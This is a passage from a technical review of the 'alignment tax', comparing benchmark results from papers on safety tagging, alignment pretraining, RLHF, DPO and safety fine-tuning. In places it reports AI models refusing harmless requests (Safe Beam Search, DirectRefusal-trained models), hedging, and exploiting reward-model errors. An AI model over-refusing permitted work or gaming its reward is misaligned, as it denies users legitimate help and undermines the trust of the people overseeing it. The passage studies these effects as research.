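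Maini and colleagues compare the last two rows, about 8% against about 30%, and conclude that tags should be added during pretraining. This comparison probably overstates the effect of the tags' timing. The 8% model appears to have also been trained on the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons, which brought the rate down to 20% without any tags. Tags and the new decoding method then removed about another 12 points. Adding tags only in fine-tuning removed about 9 points from the raw-data rate of 38.8%. In relative terms, the pretraining tags still did much better, cutting the rate by 58%, compared with a little under a quarter for the fine-tuning tags.

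Adding tags late may also reduce capability. When Korbak and colleagues added control tokens to a pretrained model, its capabilities dropped noticeably over the first 100 million tokens of further training. The model had to learn vocabulary items it had never seen, an adjustment that a model trained with tags from the start avoids.

### The missing row

Maini and colleagues claim that their safety methods don't degrade performance. The benchmark table in the September 2025 version of the paper shows averages within a point of each other for raw, filtered and rewritten data, but has no row for the tagged model. It therefore supports the claim for filtering and rewriting, but doesn't show how the tag affects performance. They also tested 300 harmless requests on sensitive topics and found no loss of helpfulness, although in their introduction they mention a modest increase in unnecessary refusals.

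A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to an answer. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and varied when they added the safety data. Until then, each model trained only on safe text.

| Safety data begins after | Average of seven benchmarks | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
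|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of training | 37.2% | 12.7% | 7.4% |
| 20% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 6.1% |
| 60% | 35.6% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Never (safe text only) | 36.1% | 6.0% | 4.9% |

Including safety data from the start did no visible harm, and Sam and colleagues suggest it may even help. Most of the apparent benefit comes from TriviaQA, a test of factual questions. Without TriviaQA, the model that had safety data from the start averages 41.3%, and the model trained only on safe text averages 41.1%.

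The table doesn't isolate the effect of the tags. Sam and colleagues trained models both with and without them, but the table has only one row per starting point, with no label showing whether those models were trained with tags. It also has no row for standard pretraining on raw data. That row can't be taken from the earlier paper, because the two papers' scores clearly come from different test conditions. A model trained only on safe text got 34.6% on TriviaQA in the earlier paper and 6.0% in the later one.

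With Safe Beam Search, models trained on safety data from early on refused harmless instructions slightly more often than the other models. The answers they did give were more often helpful, so users could be better or worse off overall.

The compute used for scoring is easier to estimate, and it was large. One of Maini and colleagues' two classifiers was a language model with about 7 billion parameters, four times the size of the model being trained. Such a classifier needs about 14 billion operations to read a token, while training the smaller model on that token takes about 10 billion. Scoring a text once therefore took more compute than training on it once. Developers can reuse the scores for later and larger models, which would spread the scoring compute across them, but judging harm in context evidently required a much bigger scorer than detecting insults did in 2023.

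### Alignment documents without tags at 6.9 billion parameters

Pretraining can also instill a preference without tags. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) left the existing text unchanged and added untagged synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations. These documents made up about 1% of the training data. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were also trained on 550 billion tokens of other text.

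Tice and colleagues gave the models short scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. The added documents reduced the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. The rate fell from 40% to 6% on questions from textbooks, for which the team had generated no matching documents.

Every model received the same fine-tuning and direct preference optimization before its general ability was tested. Besides the full-length version, one variant added the documents only during midtraining, roughly the last tenth of base-model training, and another added them in a short extra phase at the end.

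| Benchmark (scores in %) | No added documents | Added throughout | Added in midtraining | Added at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 53 | 51 | 47 | 47 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 85 | 74 | 83 | 83 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 35 | 30 | 37 | 36 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 66 | 55 | 58 | 63 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 62 | 62 | 62 | 61 |
| PopQA (facts) | 11 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
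| CUTE (letters and spelling) | 33 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| Average | 49 | 45 | 47 | 47 |

The largest average loss calculated from the task scores is about 4.6 percentage points (from 49.3 to 44.7 before rounding), although Tice and colleagues describe it as at most 4. They also write that MMLU stays largely consistent, which is true of the model with documents throughout, but the two with late additions lost 6 points.

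PIQA has two options per question, so guessing gets about 50%, and the 6.9-billion-parameter baseline scored only 66%. Sam and colleagues' much smaller models scored 75% or more on the same benchmark. Physical common sense doesn't normally get worse with size, so the fine-tuned models were probably having trouble with the test's format. The drop from 66% to 55% may be at least partly due to the same problem rather than lost knowledge.

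The difference in scores could also be due to chance. Tice and colleagues didn't repeat training runs with different random seeds because each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor. The model trained with documents throughout also received its training data in a different order from the baseline. They also point out that other researchers had tuned the underlying dataset, DCLM, for good scores on several of these benchmarks, so adding almost anything to it might lower those scores.

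No one has compared tagging with adding documents on the same baseline and benchmarks, so it would be hasty to conclude that tagging harms capability less. In the study, which had one run per model, a change to 1% of the data coincided with an 11-point drop on two of the seven tests. An experiment of this kind could easily miss the 0.7-point difference that Korbak and colleagues saw on GLUE.

### Quality tags at 7.5 and 12 billion parameters

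The most optimistic results come from tags unrelated to safety. *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu et al., 2026) claims that labelling text by quality makes training more efficient at every stage, from pretraining to fine-tuning. If safety tags had the same effect, they would improve capability rather than reduce it.

Cui and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, had a language model grade each document from 1 to 5 on writing style, expertise, educational value, factual accuracy and concision. The model also gave an overall grade and wrote a short critique. They turned the overall grade into one of five labels, from "low" to "high", and put the label in front of the document. In other experiments they used the critique instead. The labels were ordinary words rather than special tokens, and the training objective was still next-token prediction.

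At test time, the model gets a label before the question. Cui and colleagues also tested the standard model with the same labels, in case a phrase such as "high" helps a model that has never trained with it. This precaution proved worthwhile in one experiment, where the standard model's average rose from 46.8 to 49.6 with the best of 50 critiques as a prompt and no change to its training.

The main pretraining experiment used a 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on roughly 106 billion tokens. Only a subset of maths and code documents was labelled.

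| Benchmark | Standard pretraining | With quality labels |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 35.8 | 50.2 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| HumanEval (code) | 32.8 | 37.7 |
| MBPP (code) | 50.2 | 58.4 |
| MMLU | 40.4 | 42.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 19.6 | 24.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 58.1 | 56.1 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 65.6 | 65.8 |
| Average | 43.1 | 48.7 |

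The gains are largest in maths and code, the subjects of the labelled documents. In further experiments, Cui and colleagues found that training with labels could reach the same score as training without them using up to 2.8 times less compute, including the compute for grading. If the tax is measured as extra compute, as Leike suggests, it is about minus 64% at best. Labels helped less in fine-tuning, where they raised the average score by 0.8 to 1.7 points on three datasets.

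Another experiment used a 12-billion-parameter model at two stages of pretraining, after 12 and 18 trillion tokens, and added up to 34 billion tokens of maths or code. The results look less impressive compared with the model's scores before the extra training.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 12 trillion tokens | 82.9 | 56.7 | 43.8 | 49.1 |
| Plus standard training | 77.9 | 60.0 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
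| Plus labelled training | 84.2 | 66.9 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| After 18 trillion tokens | 92.1 | 77.6 | 59.0 | 59.6 |
| Plus standard training | 78.3 | 66.1 | 59.7 | 60.0 |
| Plus labelled training | 87.5 | 69.6 | 70.0 | 55.3 |

With the 12-trillion-token model, labelled training beat both standard training and the starting model on every test. With the 18-trillion-token model, the extra maths training made the model worse at maths with or without labels. On GSM8K, labelled training scored 9.2 points above standard training but 4.6 points below the starting model. A developer with the 18-trillion-token model would have been better off skipping the maths data, though the labelled code data raised HumanEval by 11 points.

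### From quality tags to safety tags

The benefit of quality labels depends on what they measure. A label, like the "good" token, shifts the model's odds between two answers only to the extent that the grader tends to prefer one of them.

Suppose a model gets a maths problem right 40% of the time, which is odds of 2 to 3. If the grader is twice as likely to rate a correct solution "high" as an incorrect one, conditioning the model on "high" raises the odds to 4 to 3, or 57%. A toxicity classifier's rating doesn't depend on whether the solution is correct, so conditioning on its tag would leave the model at 40%.

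The large gains are therefore weak evidence of what a safety tag would do. Cui and colleagues make a similar distinction between their work and Korbak's, which used tags for alignment rather than ability. Cui's grades don't measure safety either, because none of the five criteria mentions harm. A clear, accurate and concise guide to writing malware could score well on all of them.

A more modest finding does hold in a larger model. When Cui and colleagues continued training the 7.5-billion-parameter model from an early checkpoint on general data, it averaged 53.1 with the best label in front of the questions and 46.8 with no label, the same as the standard model. Learning the labels apparently took no measurable capacity away from everything else, which was one of the worries about tagging in a network of 124 million parameters. The test was mild, however, because it used one label per document,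 on about 15% of the data, while Korbak and colleagues tagged nearly every sentence or line.

Some tags affect both safety and ability. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models trained with each document's source as a tag. This method improved performance on downstream tasks. Putting the address of English Wikipedia in front of the text also made the output less toxic, as measured on 4,096 samples with Detoxify, the classifier Korbak and colleagues used. The address lowered toxicity in a standard model too, but by less. Wikipedia is mostly polite and accurate, so a tag that points to it can improve both safety and ability. A toxicity tag selects only for politeness, and plenty of polite text on the internet is wrong.

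## The view that RLHF lowers general ability

The best-known evidence that RLHF makes a model less capable comes from OpenAI. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on public benchmarks and found that reinforcement learning had lowered the scores on most of them. They recovered much, but not all, of the loss by mixing ordinary text back into training.

### What InstructGPT lost

The worst losses were in reading and translation. SQuADv2 consists of questions about a passage, including some that the passage doesn't answer. DROP is similar, but its questions take some counting or arithmetic, and QuAC puts the questions in a conversation. HellaSwag tests common sense by offering several endings for a short description. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models, with and without a few solved examples in the prompt:

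| Benchmark | Solved examples | GPT-3 | Supervised tuning only | PPO | PPO with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | No | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2 | Yes | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | No | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | Yes | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC | No | 42.6 | 45.2 | 34.5 | 41.6 |
| QuAC | Yes | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French to English | No | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
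| French to English | Yes | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | No | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag | Yes | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The reading scores are F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. The translation scores are BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. HellaSwag uses accuracy.

The PPO model did worse than GPT-3 in every row of the table. Without examples in the prompt, it lost 20.6 points on SQuADv2, 14.5 on DROP and 14.8 on translation. It gained on a few other tests, including RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Its RTE score rose from 56.3 to 70.4.

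The losses also grew with model size. On SQuADv2 without examples, PPO lowered scores by 6.6 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 11.2 at 6 billion and 20.6 at 175 billion. On DROP, the losses at the same sizes were 3.0, 7.6 and 14.5 points. Some other large models have gained from RLHF, but the InstructGPT results don't support the idea that the tax disappears with scale.

Reinforcement learning may not have caused all of this loss. On DROP without examples in the prompt, supervised tuning alone lowered the score from 27.5 to 15.8, most of the drop to PPO's 13.1. The comparison is imperfect because PPO started from a different supervised model. The one scored here had 16 passes over the contractors' examples, while PPO's starting model had two, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. Still, the result shows that supervised tuning can do this much damage by itself. SQuADv2 and translation are better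 evidence that reinforcement learning lowers ability, because the supervised model scored far higher than the PPO model on both.

### What each part of the objective does

The version with replay is called PPO-ptx, and it is the one that OpenAI named InstructGPT. With the values that Ouyang and colleagues used, its objective is

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]}_{\text{reward}}-0.02\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]}_{\text{drift}}+27.8\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining text}}\big[\log\pi^{\text{RL}}(x)\big]}_{\text{replay}}$$

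The reward term used about 31,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers, over 96% of them in English, so it does not protect skills that customers rarely asked for.

The drift penalty is weak. If training makes a response 22,000 times as likely, the penalty is 0.02 times the natural logarithm of 22,000, or about 0.2. A reward gap of 0.2 means that a contractor would prefer one response to the other about 55% of the time, so a very slight preference can offset the penalty for an enormous change in probability. The penalty also applies only to responses to the same customer prompts, so it does not restrict changes in the model's behavior on other text.

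Replay is the only part of the objective that covers anything beyond customer requests. Ouyang and colleagues used eight pretraining examples for every response the model generated, which doubled the training time.

They also tested whether a stronger drift penalty would have the same effect. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, they raised the coefficient to 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, and measured drift from the original GPT-3 model. The scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still didn't recover, and the reward fell sharply. Replaying broader data with a coefficient of 20 or more restored both scores with little loss of reward. Together, these results are strong evidence that the narrow training data caused much of the tax.

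At 175 billion parameters, replay recovered about 78% of the zero-shot loss on SQuADv2 and 69% of the loss on translation, but only 15% of the loss on DROP. The model with replay scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag. Contractors liked its responses about as much as those of the PPO model without replay.

But replay lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. With six sample questions and answers in the prompt, the 175-billion-parameter PPO model gave truthful and informative answers 75% of the time, compared with 25% for GPT-3. Replay lowered this to 69%. When the prompt also included an instruction to be careful, replay lowered the rate from 59% to 32%. Ordinary internet text contains many falsehoods, so it isn't surprising that more training on it brought some of them back.

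### How much was really forgotten?

Part of the measured loss probably comes from the format of the answers. For example, the correct answer to one DROP question about a city's second-largest age group is "25 to 44". A model that replies "The second largest age group was 25 to 44" is also correct, but only three of the nine words match, so it gets an F1 of about 0.5 on a simple word count. Reinforcement learning on customer requests could easily teach a model to reply in full sentences.

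Solved examples in the prompt show the model what format to use and considerably reduce the remaining loss. On DROP, the InstructGPT model trails GPT-3 by 12.3 points without examples and by 1.9 with them. At 6 billion parameters, replay appears not to help on SQuADv2 without examples. The model with replay scores 47.2, and the one trained with plain PPO scores 47.4. With examples, the model with replay scores 63.8, slightly above the original GPT-3 model of that size, so it evidently still had the ability.

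This explanation doesn't work as well for PPO without replay. Even with examples, the 175-billion-parameter model scored 17.8 points below GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and 13.4 below it on translation. On SQuADv2, it may have ignored the examples and kept answering questions when the right response was "Not in background". But translation has no questions that the model should decline to answer, and scoring a third lower on BLEU after seeing 15 sample translations looks much more like damage to the model's ability.

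### Trading reward against ability

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) also found this problem in open models. Their paper, *Speciality vs Generality*, first covered supervised fine-tuning, and they later revised it to include RLHF. They tracked the reward and benchmark scores of OpenLLaMA-3B during training. As the reward rose, performance on common-sense questions, reading comprehension and translation from French fell.

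Lin and colleagues trained mainly with rejection sampling. In each round, the model generates 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picks the best response to each prompt, and the model is trained to imitate those responses. The updates are supervised, but the method is close to RLHF because the reward model determines what the model learns. They also ran PPO and direct preference optimization (DPO).

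They compared several ways of keeping the old abilities, and the simplest worked best overall. It consists of averaging the parameters of the models from before and after RLHF:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=\alpha\,\theta_{\text{RLHF}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0$$

If a parameter was 0.30 before RLHF and 0.40 after, $\alpha=0.5$ gives 0.35. A developer can try several values of $\alpha$ on a finished model without further training and choose the preferred balance between reward and ability.

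Averaging gave a better balance than raising the KL penalty in PPO. It also beat replay on common sense and translation, while replay did better on reading. Lin and colleagues replayed up to four times as much pretraining text as they had alignment data, or about 1.6 billion tokens. That is roughly 0.13% of OpenLLaMA's original 1.2 trillion. (They give the share as 0.03%, which fits the 400 million tokens of alignment data instead.) Some abilities may hardly appear in such a small sample.

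Lin and colleagues offer an explanation, based on a simplified one-layer model, for why averaging two sets of parameters can give a better model. If two networks have learned different clues for similar tasks, the average can use both sets, and the clues are less likely to fail all at once. Averaging doesn't help if the tasks have nothing in common. Even tasks as different as chatting politely and translating French depend on knowing what words mean, and the early layers of a network handle much of that work, so averaging should help most in those layers.

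The results matched this prediction. When the researchers averaged only the first 8 of OpenLLaMA's 26 layers, both the reward and the benchmark scores went up. They then developed a version with a separate averaging ratio for each third of the network. They chose the ratios by maximizing the probability of about 2,000 high-reward responses that the RLHF model had written, so they didn't need data from the tasks they were trying to protect.

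Here is what this version did to Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model based on Mistral-7B, at an average ratio of 0.2:

| Measure | Zephyr-7B-β | After averaging | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 | 8.10% | 9.32% | +1.22 |
| Reading comprehension (F1) | 37.47 | 38.93 | +1.46 |
| Common sense (accuracy) | 66.34 | 66.55 | +0.21 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 36.55 | 37.23 | +0.68 |

So averaging improved the scores a little without making the model a worse assistant. The table has no scores from before preference training, so we cannot calculate how much of the tax averaging removed. Zephyr's preference training used DPO rather than reinforcement learning.

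The ratio of 0.2 is also puzzling. By the formula above, it would mean a model that is four-fifths unaligned, which shouldn't win more often than the fully aligned one. The result makes more sense under the definition in the paper's first version, where $\alpha$ was the share of the earlier model. Either way, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that averaging reduces the tax without eliminating it.

### Why RLHF might do this

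**Forgetting.** A network uses the same parameters for many skills. When training covers only some of them, an update that improves a chat response can damage translation, and the training objective doesn't penalize the damage. In supervised experiments, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Galactica-1.3B, a scientific language model, on multiple-choice medical questions and tested it on other tasks. The less a task resembled the training questions, the more the model's performance tended to drop. It dropped most on following general instructions, which don't involve multiple choice or medicine.

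**Over-optimization of the reward model.** OpenAI's reward models predicted the preferences of the contractors they had learned from only about 72% of the time. (The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so there wasn't much room for improvement.) Reinforcement learning can amplify the mistakes. Without replay, the ideal solution to the RLHF objective, which *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* sets out, is

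$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi^{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $\pi^{\text{ref}}$ is the model before reinforcement learning. If the reward model scores a bad response 0.1 too high and $\beta$ is 0.02, the odds of that response go up by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. Real training stops well short of the ideal solution, but this is the direction in which it pushes.

InstructGPT's hedging may be an example. When Ouyang and colleagues asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that there was no way to predict it accurately. They suspect the model hedges partly because they told contractors to reward humility, and the reward model learned to give hedging higher scores. Such an answer would count as wrong on a benchmark. The researchers also found that contractors gave poor ratings to a model trained with no KL penalty,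 as one would expect if it had exploited the reward model's errors.

Some bad results of PPO come from failed training runs rather than an alignment tax. Lin and colleagues describe runs in which the model suddenly began to refuse prompts or break off mid-sentence. The reward dropped as well, so training had collapsed and the model wasn't exploiting the reward model. They ran PPO three times and kept the best model. A team that didn't notice a partial collapse could easily mistake it for an alignment tax.

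The same formula implies that RLHF concentrates probability on fewer responses. With $\beta=0.02$, if one response scores 0.2 higher than another, RLHF multiplies its odds relative to the other by about 22,000. This matters when a model gets several attempts at a problem, but it needn't affect a benchmark that takes one answer per question. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 89% of the time, but extra attempts don't help if the model writes the same wrong solution every time.

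Ouyang and colleagues have some indirect evidence of narrowing. They gave the models pairs of sentences that differ in a detail such as "he" or "she" and measured the entropy of the choice, which is 1 bit for an even split and 0 for complete certainty. On the Winogender pairs, GPT-3's average was 0.735, about what a 79–21 split would give. After PPO it was 0.618, closer to 85–15. Supervised tuning had lowered it further, to 0.503, and the model with replay averaged 0.737. Narrowing wasn't specific to reinforcement learning here, and pretraining text seems to have reversed it.

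### The "safety tax" and other recent measurements

Recent evidence includes much larger losses, but little of it comes from RLHF. The best-known results concern reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used supervised tuning to train several such models, with 32 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests. They used 1,000 examples from either DirectRefusal, which has a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, or SafeChain, which has long chains of thought.

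The main results come from testing a model called s1.1-32B on AIME 2024 (competition maths), GPQA (very hard science questions) and MATH500 (maths problems).

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| Plus SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |
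| Plus DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model almost perfectly safe on this test but lowered its reasoning score by 30.9 points, leaving it worse at reasoning than before it learned to reason. The training took ten minutes on eight GPUs. SafeChain lowered the reasoning score by 7.1 points, though AIME has only 30 problems, so the drop on that test amounts to three problems.

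It is more likely that the model learned to think briefly, or even to refuse, when given a maths problem than that it lost its mathematical ability in ten minutes of training. All 1,000 training examples showed brief thinking followed by a refusal, and all the questions were harmful, so nothing in the data taught the model to treat harmless questions differently. The defect would still be serious, but a developer might fix it by adding some ordinary problems to the data.

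Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable in this kind of pipeline, but their results varied by model. After training on SafeChain data, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only one point on GPQA, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO-32B lost eight points, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek model lost less because a related DeepSeek model had written the data, so its style was already similar to the model's own.

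Other researchers have adopted the term but disagree somewhat about what it means. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as safety tuning that "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance", which assumes a loss that ought to be tested empirically. The survey also notes that existing remedies still leave a slight loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several of these remedies, including one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. It also cites a finding that safety data with shorter reasoning gives a better trade-off, but length can't be the only factor, since DirectRefusal had the shortest reasoning and did the most harm.

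The 16.7-point loss on GSM8K in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* isn't a result of reinforcement learning either, because the paper trained its dialogue models, including Qwen2.5-7B, with DPO. This training is held in a small extra layer whose influence the user can adjust. A strength of 0 gives the supervised model, 1 gives the model as trained, and 2 gives the layer more influence than it had in training. In theory, going from 1 to 2 has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

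At strength 2, Qwen2.5-7B's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of chat quality, rose from 8.3% to 50.3%. But its score for the second turn of a conversation fell from 7.0 to 5.6 out of 10, while ordinary DPO on the whole network raised that score to 7.8. So the extra layer seems to have caused some harm that preference training doesn't normally cause, and it may have contributed to the maths loss too. The 30-point loss on a routing task in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* also came from DPO.

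| Model that lost ability | Training | Reinforcement learning from a learned reward? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175B (2022) | PPO | Yes |
| OpenLLaMA-3B (2023) | Rejection sampling, DPO, PPO | Yes for PPO, partly for rejection sampling |
| s1.1-32B and two others (2025) | Supervised tuning on safety data | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B (2025) | DPO | No |

The direct evidence against RLHF is therefore the older half of the table. The newer results support the forgetting explanation, since they show how much a model can lose after training on narrow data. But they come from supervised tuning, which trains the model to imitate text that somebody else wrote. In PPO the model learns from its own responses, which are closer to what it would have written anyway, so a loss from supervised tuning doesn't establish that PPO would cause the same loss.

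Reinforcement learning has also begun to appear in work on the safety tax. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes a method that applies supervised tuning on safety reasoning, then reinforcement learning, and aims to make a reasoning model safer without reducing its general ability. It measures the tax against the reasoning model just before safety training, and its definition allows the tax to be zero. The choice of baseline matters a good deal because Huang and colleagues' SafeChain model is 7.1 points worse than the reasoning model it came from, but 15.6 points better than the model before that. SAVeR$^2$ uses verifiable rewards, which don't depend on a model of human preferences, so even a clear result wouldn't show what human feedback does to reasoning.

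## The view that RLHF's cost is small or absent

A month after OpenAI published its InstructGPT results, researchers at Anthropic reported almost the opposite. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked whether alignment training makes a model less capable, and for large models they answered "an almost-categorical no". A year later, OpenAI found no overall loss of capability in GPT-4. Experiments from 2025 suggest why reinforcement learning might do little damage, although they don't use human feedback.

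### Losses in small models, gains in large ones

Bai's team at Anthropic trained models of several sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters. Contractors talked to a model and chose between two replies at each turn. In some conversations they wanted help and picked the more helpful reply. In others they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply, which counted as the worse one in training. The reward came from a model fitted to these choices. Unlike OpenAI, the team used no written demonstrations or pretraining replay.

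Bai and colleagues averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks: MMLU, LAMBADA, HellaSwag, TriviaQA and three sets of school science questions. RLHF severely lowered the scores of small models. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher after RLHF if the prompt had no solved examples, and about the same if it had some. TriviaQA was the only benchmark on which the large models didn't improve. The paper shows these scores as curves, so the direction of each change is clearer than its size.

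The large RLHF models lost their lead when the prompt included solved examples. Greater knowledge or better reasoning should have preserved that lead, so RLHF probably taught the models how to respond to a question given on its own, which a few examples can also teach. Answer format explained part of InstructGPT's losses, and it may explain much of Anthropic's gains too.

The results on code are similar. The researchers took models already tuned on Python and gave them the usual conversational RLHF, which included hardly any code. On HumanEval, small models got worse and large ones got better. (The 3-billion-parameter model is missing because its training was unstable.) For the largest model, they tried ten combinations of sampling settings before and after RLHF and compared the best results. The RLHF model solved more problems at every number of attempts from 1 to 100. This is evidence against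 the worry that RLHF narrows a model's output so much that extra attempts stop helping. But the gains were modest, and prompting the original model with a couple of code examples worked slightly better than RLHF.

The two companies' results may differ partly because they used different benchmarks. InstructGPT lost most on translation and on questions about a passage, and Anthropic's seven benchmarks include neither. But both companies used HellaSwag. With no solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 lost 3.8 points on it after PPO, while Anthropic's large models gained. Supervised tuning on demonstrations, a step Anthropic skipped, had by itself lowered GPT-3's score by 2.8 points, so it may have caused much of the loss.

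Bai and colleagues think model size helps, because earlier research had found large models less prone to forgetting. Some of the same researchers had already reported in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that modest alignment interventions didn't harm large models. But size can't be enough, since InstructGPT's performance losses on SQuADv2 and DROP grew with model size.

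The experiment's design may also explain part of the losses in small models. The human feedback came mainly from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the small models were learning from text unlike their own. The multiple-choice prompts listed all the options, which tends to raise large models' scores and lower small models' scores. A small model that can barely handle this format could lose that ability during RLHF without losing any scientific knowledge.

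### Sparrow

DeepMind's Sparrow was a dialogue agent built on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) compared it mainly with the same Chinchilla model given only a prompt that showed good dialogue. This baseline is useful because the prompt already shows the model how to behave, so a difference in scores is less likely to come from format.

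The researchers changed only the last 16 of Chinchilla's 80 layers and penalized KL divergence from the starting model, both of which should have limited forgetting. Freezing the early layers protects the part of the network where Lin and colleagues later got good results from parameter averaging.

Sparrow did about as well as GopherCite, a larger question-answering system, at giving factual answers with evidence. Raters found 54% of Sparrow's answers plausible and supported, compared with 59% of GopherCite's, a difference well within the margin of error for 121 questions. However, GopherCite isn't Sparrow before RLHF, so the comparison is weak evidence about RLHF's effect on Sparrow's capability.

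Sparrow also did worse on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. Some of the test's questions don't give enough information, so the right answer is "I don't know". Sparrow's average bias score on these questions rose from 0.05 to 0.10, on a scale where 0 is balanced and 1 is always stereotyped. Much of the increase seems to come from the model answering "I don't know" less often. InstructGPT had the opposite problem of hedging too much, so RLHF doesn't always push models in the same direction.

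### GPT-4 before and after

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provides the most direct early evidence from a leading commercial model. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the multiple-choice parts of many exams before and after RLHF. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after, and OpenAI concluded that post-training doesn't substantially alter the model's capability.

The scores on individual exams moved much more. Here are eleven of them:

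| Exam (multiple-choice part) | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT (law school admission) | 67.0 | 72.0 | +5.0 |
| SAT Reading | 92.3 | 90.4 | −1.9 |
| SAT Writing | 90.9 | 84.1 | −6.8 |
| SAT Math | 91.4 | 86.2 | −5.2 |
| GRE Quantitative | 57.5 | 67.5 | +10.0 |
| GRE Verbal | 87.5 | 90.0 | +2.5 |
| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 51.7 | 63.3 | +11.6 |
| AP Art History | 72.5 | 66.2 | −6.3 |
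| AP Biology | 98.3 | 96.7 | −1.6 |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7 | 57.8 | −8.9 |
| AP Chemistry | 58.3 | 71.7 | +13.4 |

After RLHF, GPT-4 answered four fewer of the 45 multiple-choice questions correctly on the calculus exam and eight more of the 60 questions correctly on the chemistry exam. These changes are too small to conclude that RLHF made the model worse at calculus and better at chemistry.

The changes in the table have a standard deviation of about 8 points, so the average change across 25 exams that vary this much would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. OpenAI's test rules out an average loss as large as InstructGPT's 20 points on SQuADv2, but it could have missed a loss of two points.

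The comparison was fair to the original model. The prompts included solved questions with explanations, which showed the format, and the model wrote an explanation before choosing a letter. OpenAI left essays and other free responses out of the comparison because its sampling method for them probably favours a model that has learned to follow instructions. The result therefore covers exam knowledge and short reasoning, but not translation or long pieces of writing.

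RLHF did clearly worsen calibration. On a subset of MMLU, the probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers were close to its actual accuracy before post-training and much further from it afterwards.

Accuracy can stay the same while calibration gets worse. Suppose the original model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%, and A is right 70% of the time on questions like this. If the reward model scores A 0.04 higher than B and the KL coefficient is 0.02, as it was for InstructGPT, the ideal RLHF solution multiplies the odds of A by $e^{0.04/0.02}$, or about 7.4. The model still picks A and gets 70% of such questions right, but it now gives A a probability of about 95%, which is far too high. OpenAI doesn't explain the loss of calibration, so this is only one way it could have happened.

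GPT-4's probabilities remained informative on at least some questions. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was right on 93% of the US medical licensing questions where it gave its answers an average probability of 0.96. GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at a similar level of confidence. This compares two models rather than one model before and after RLHF, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding.

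### Why reinforcement learning might forget less

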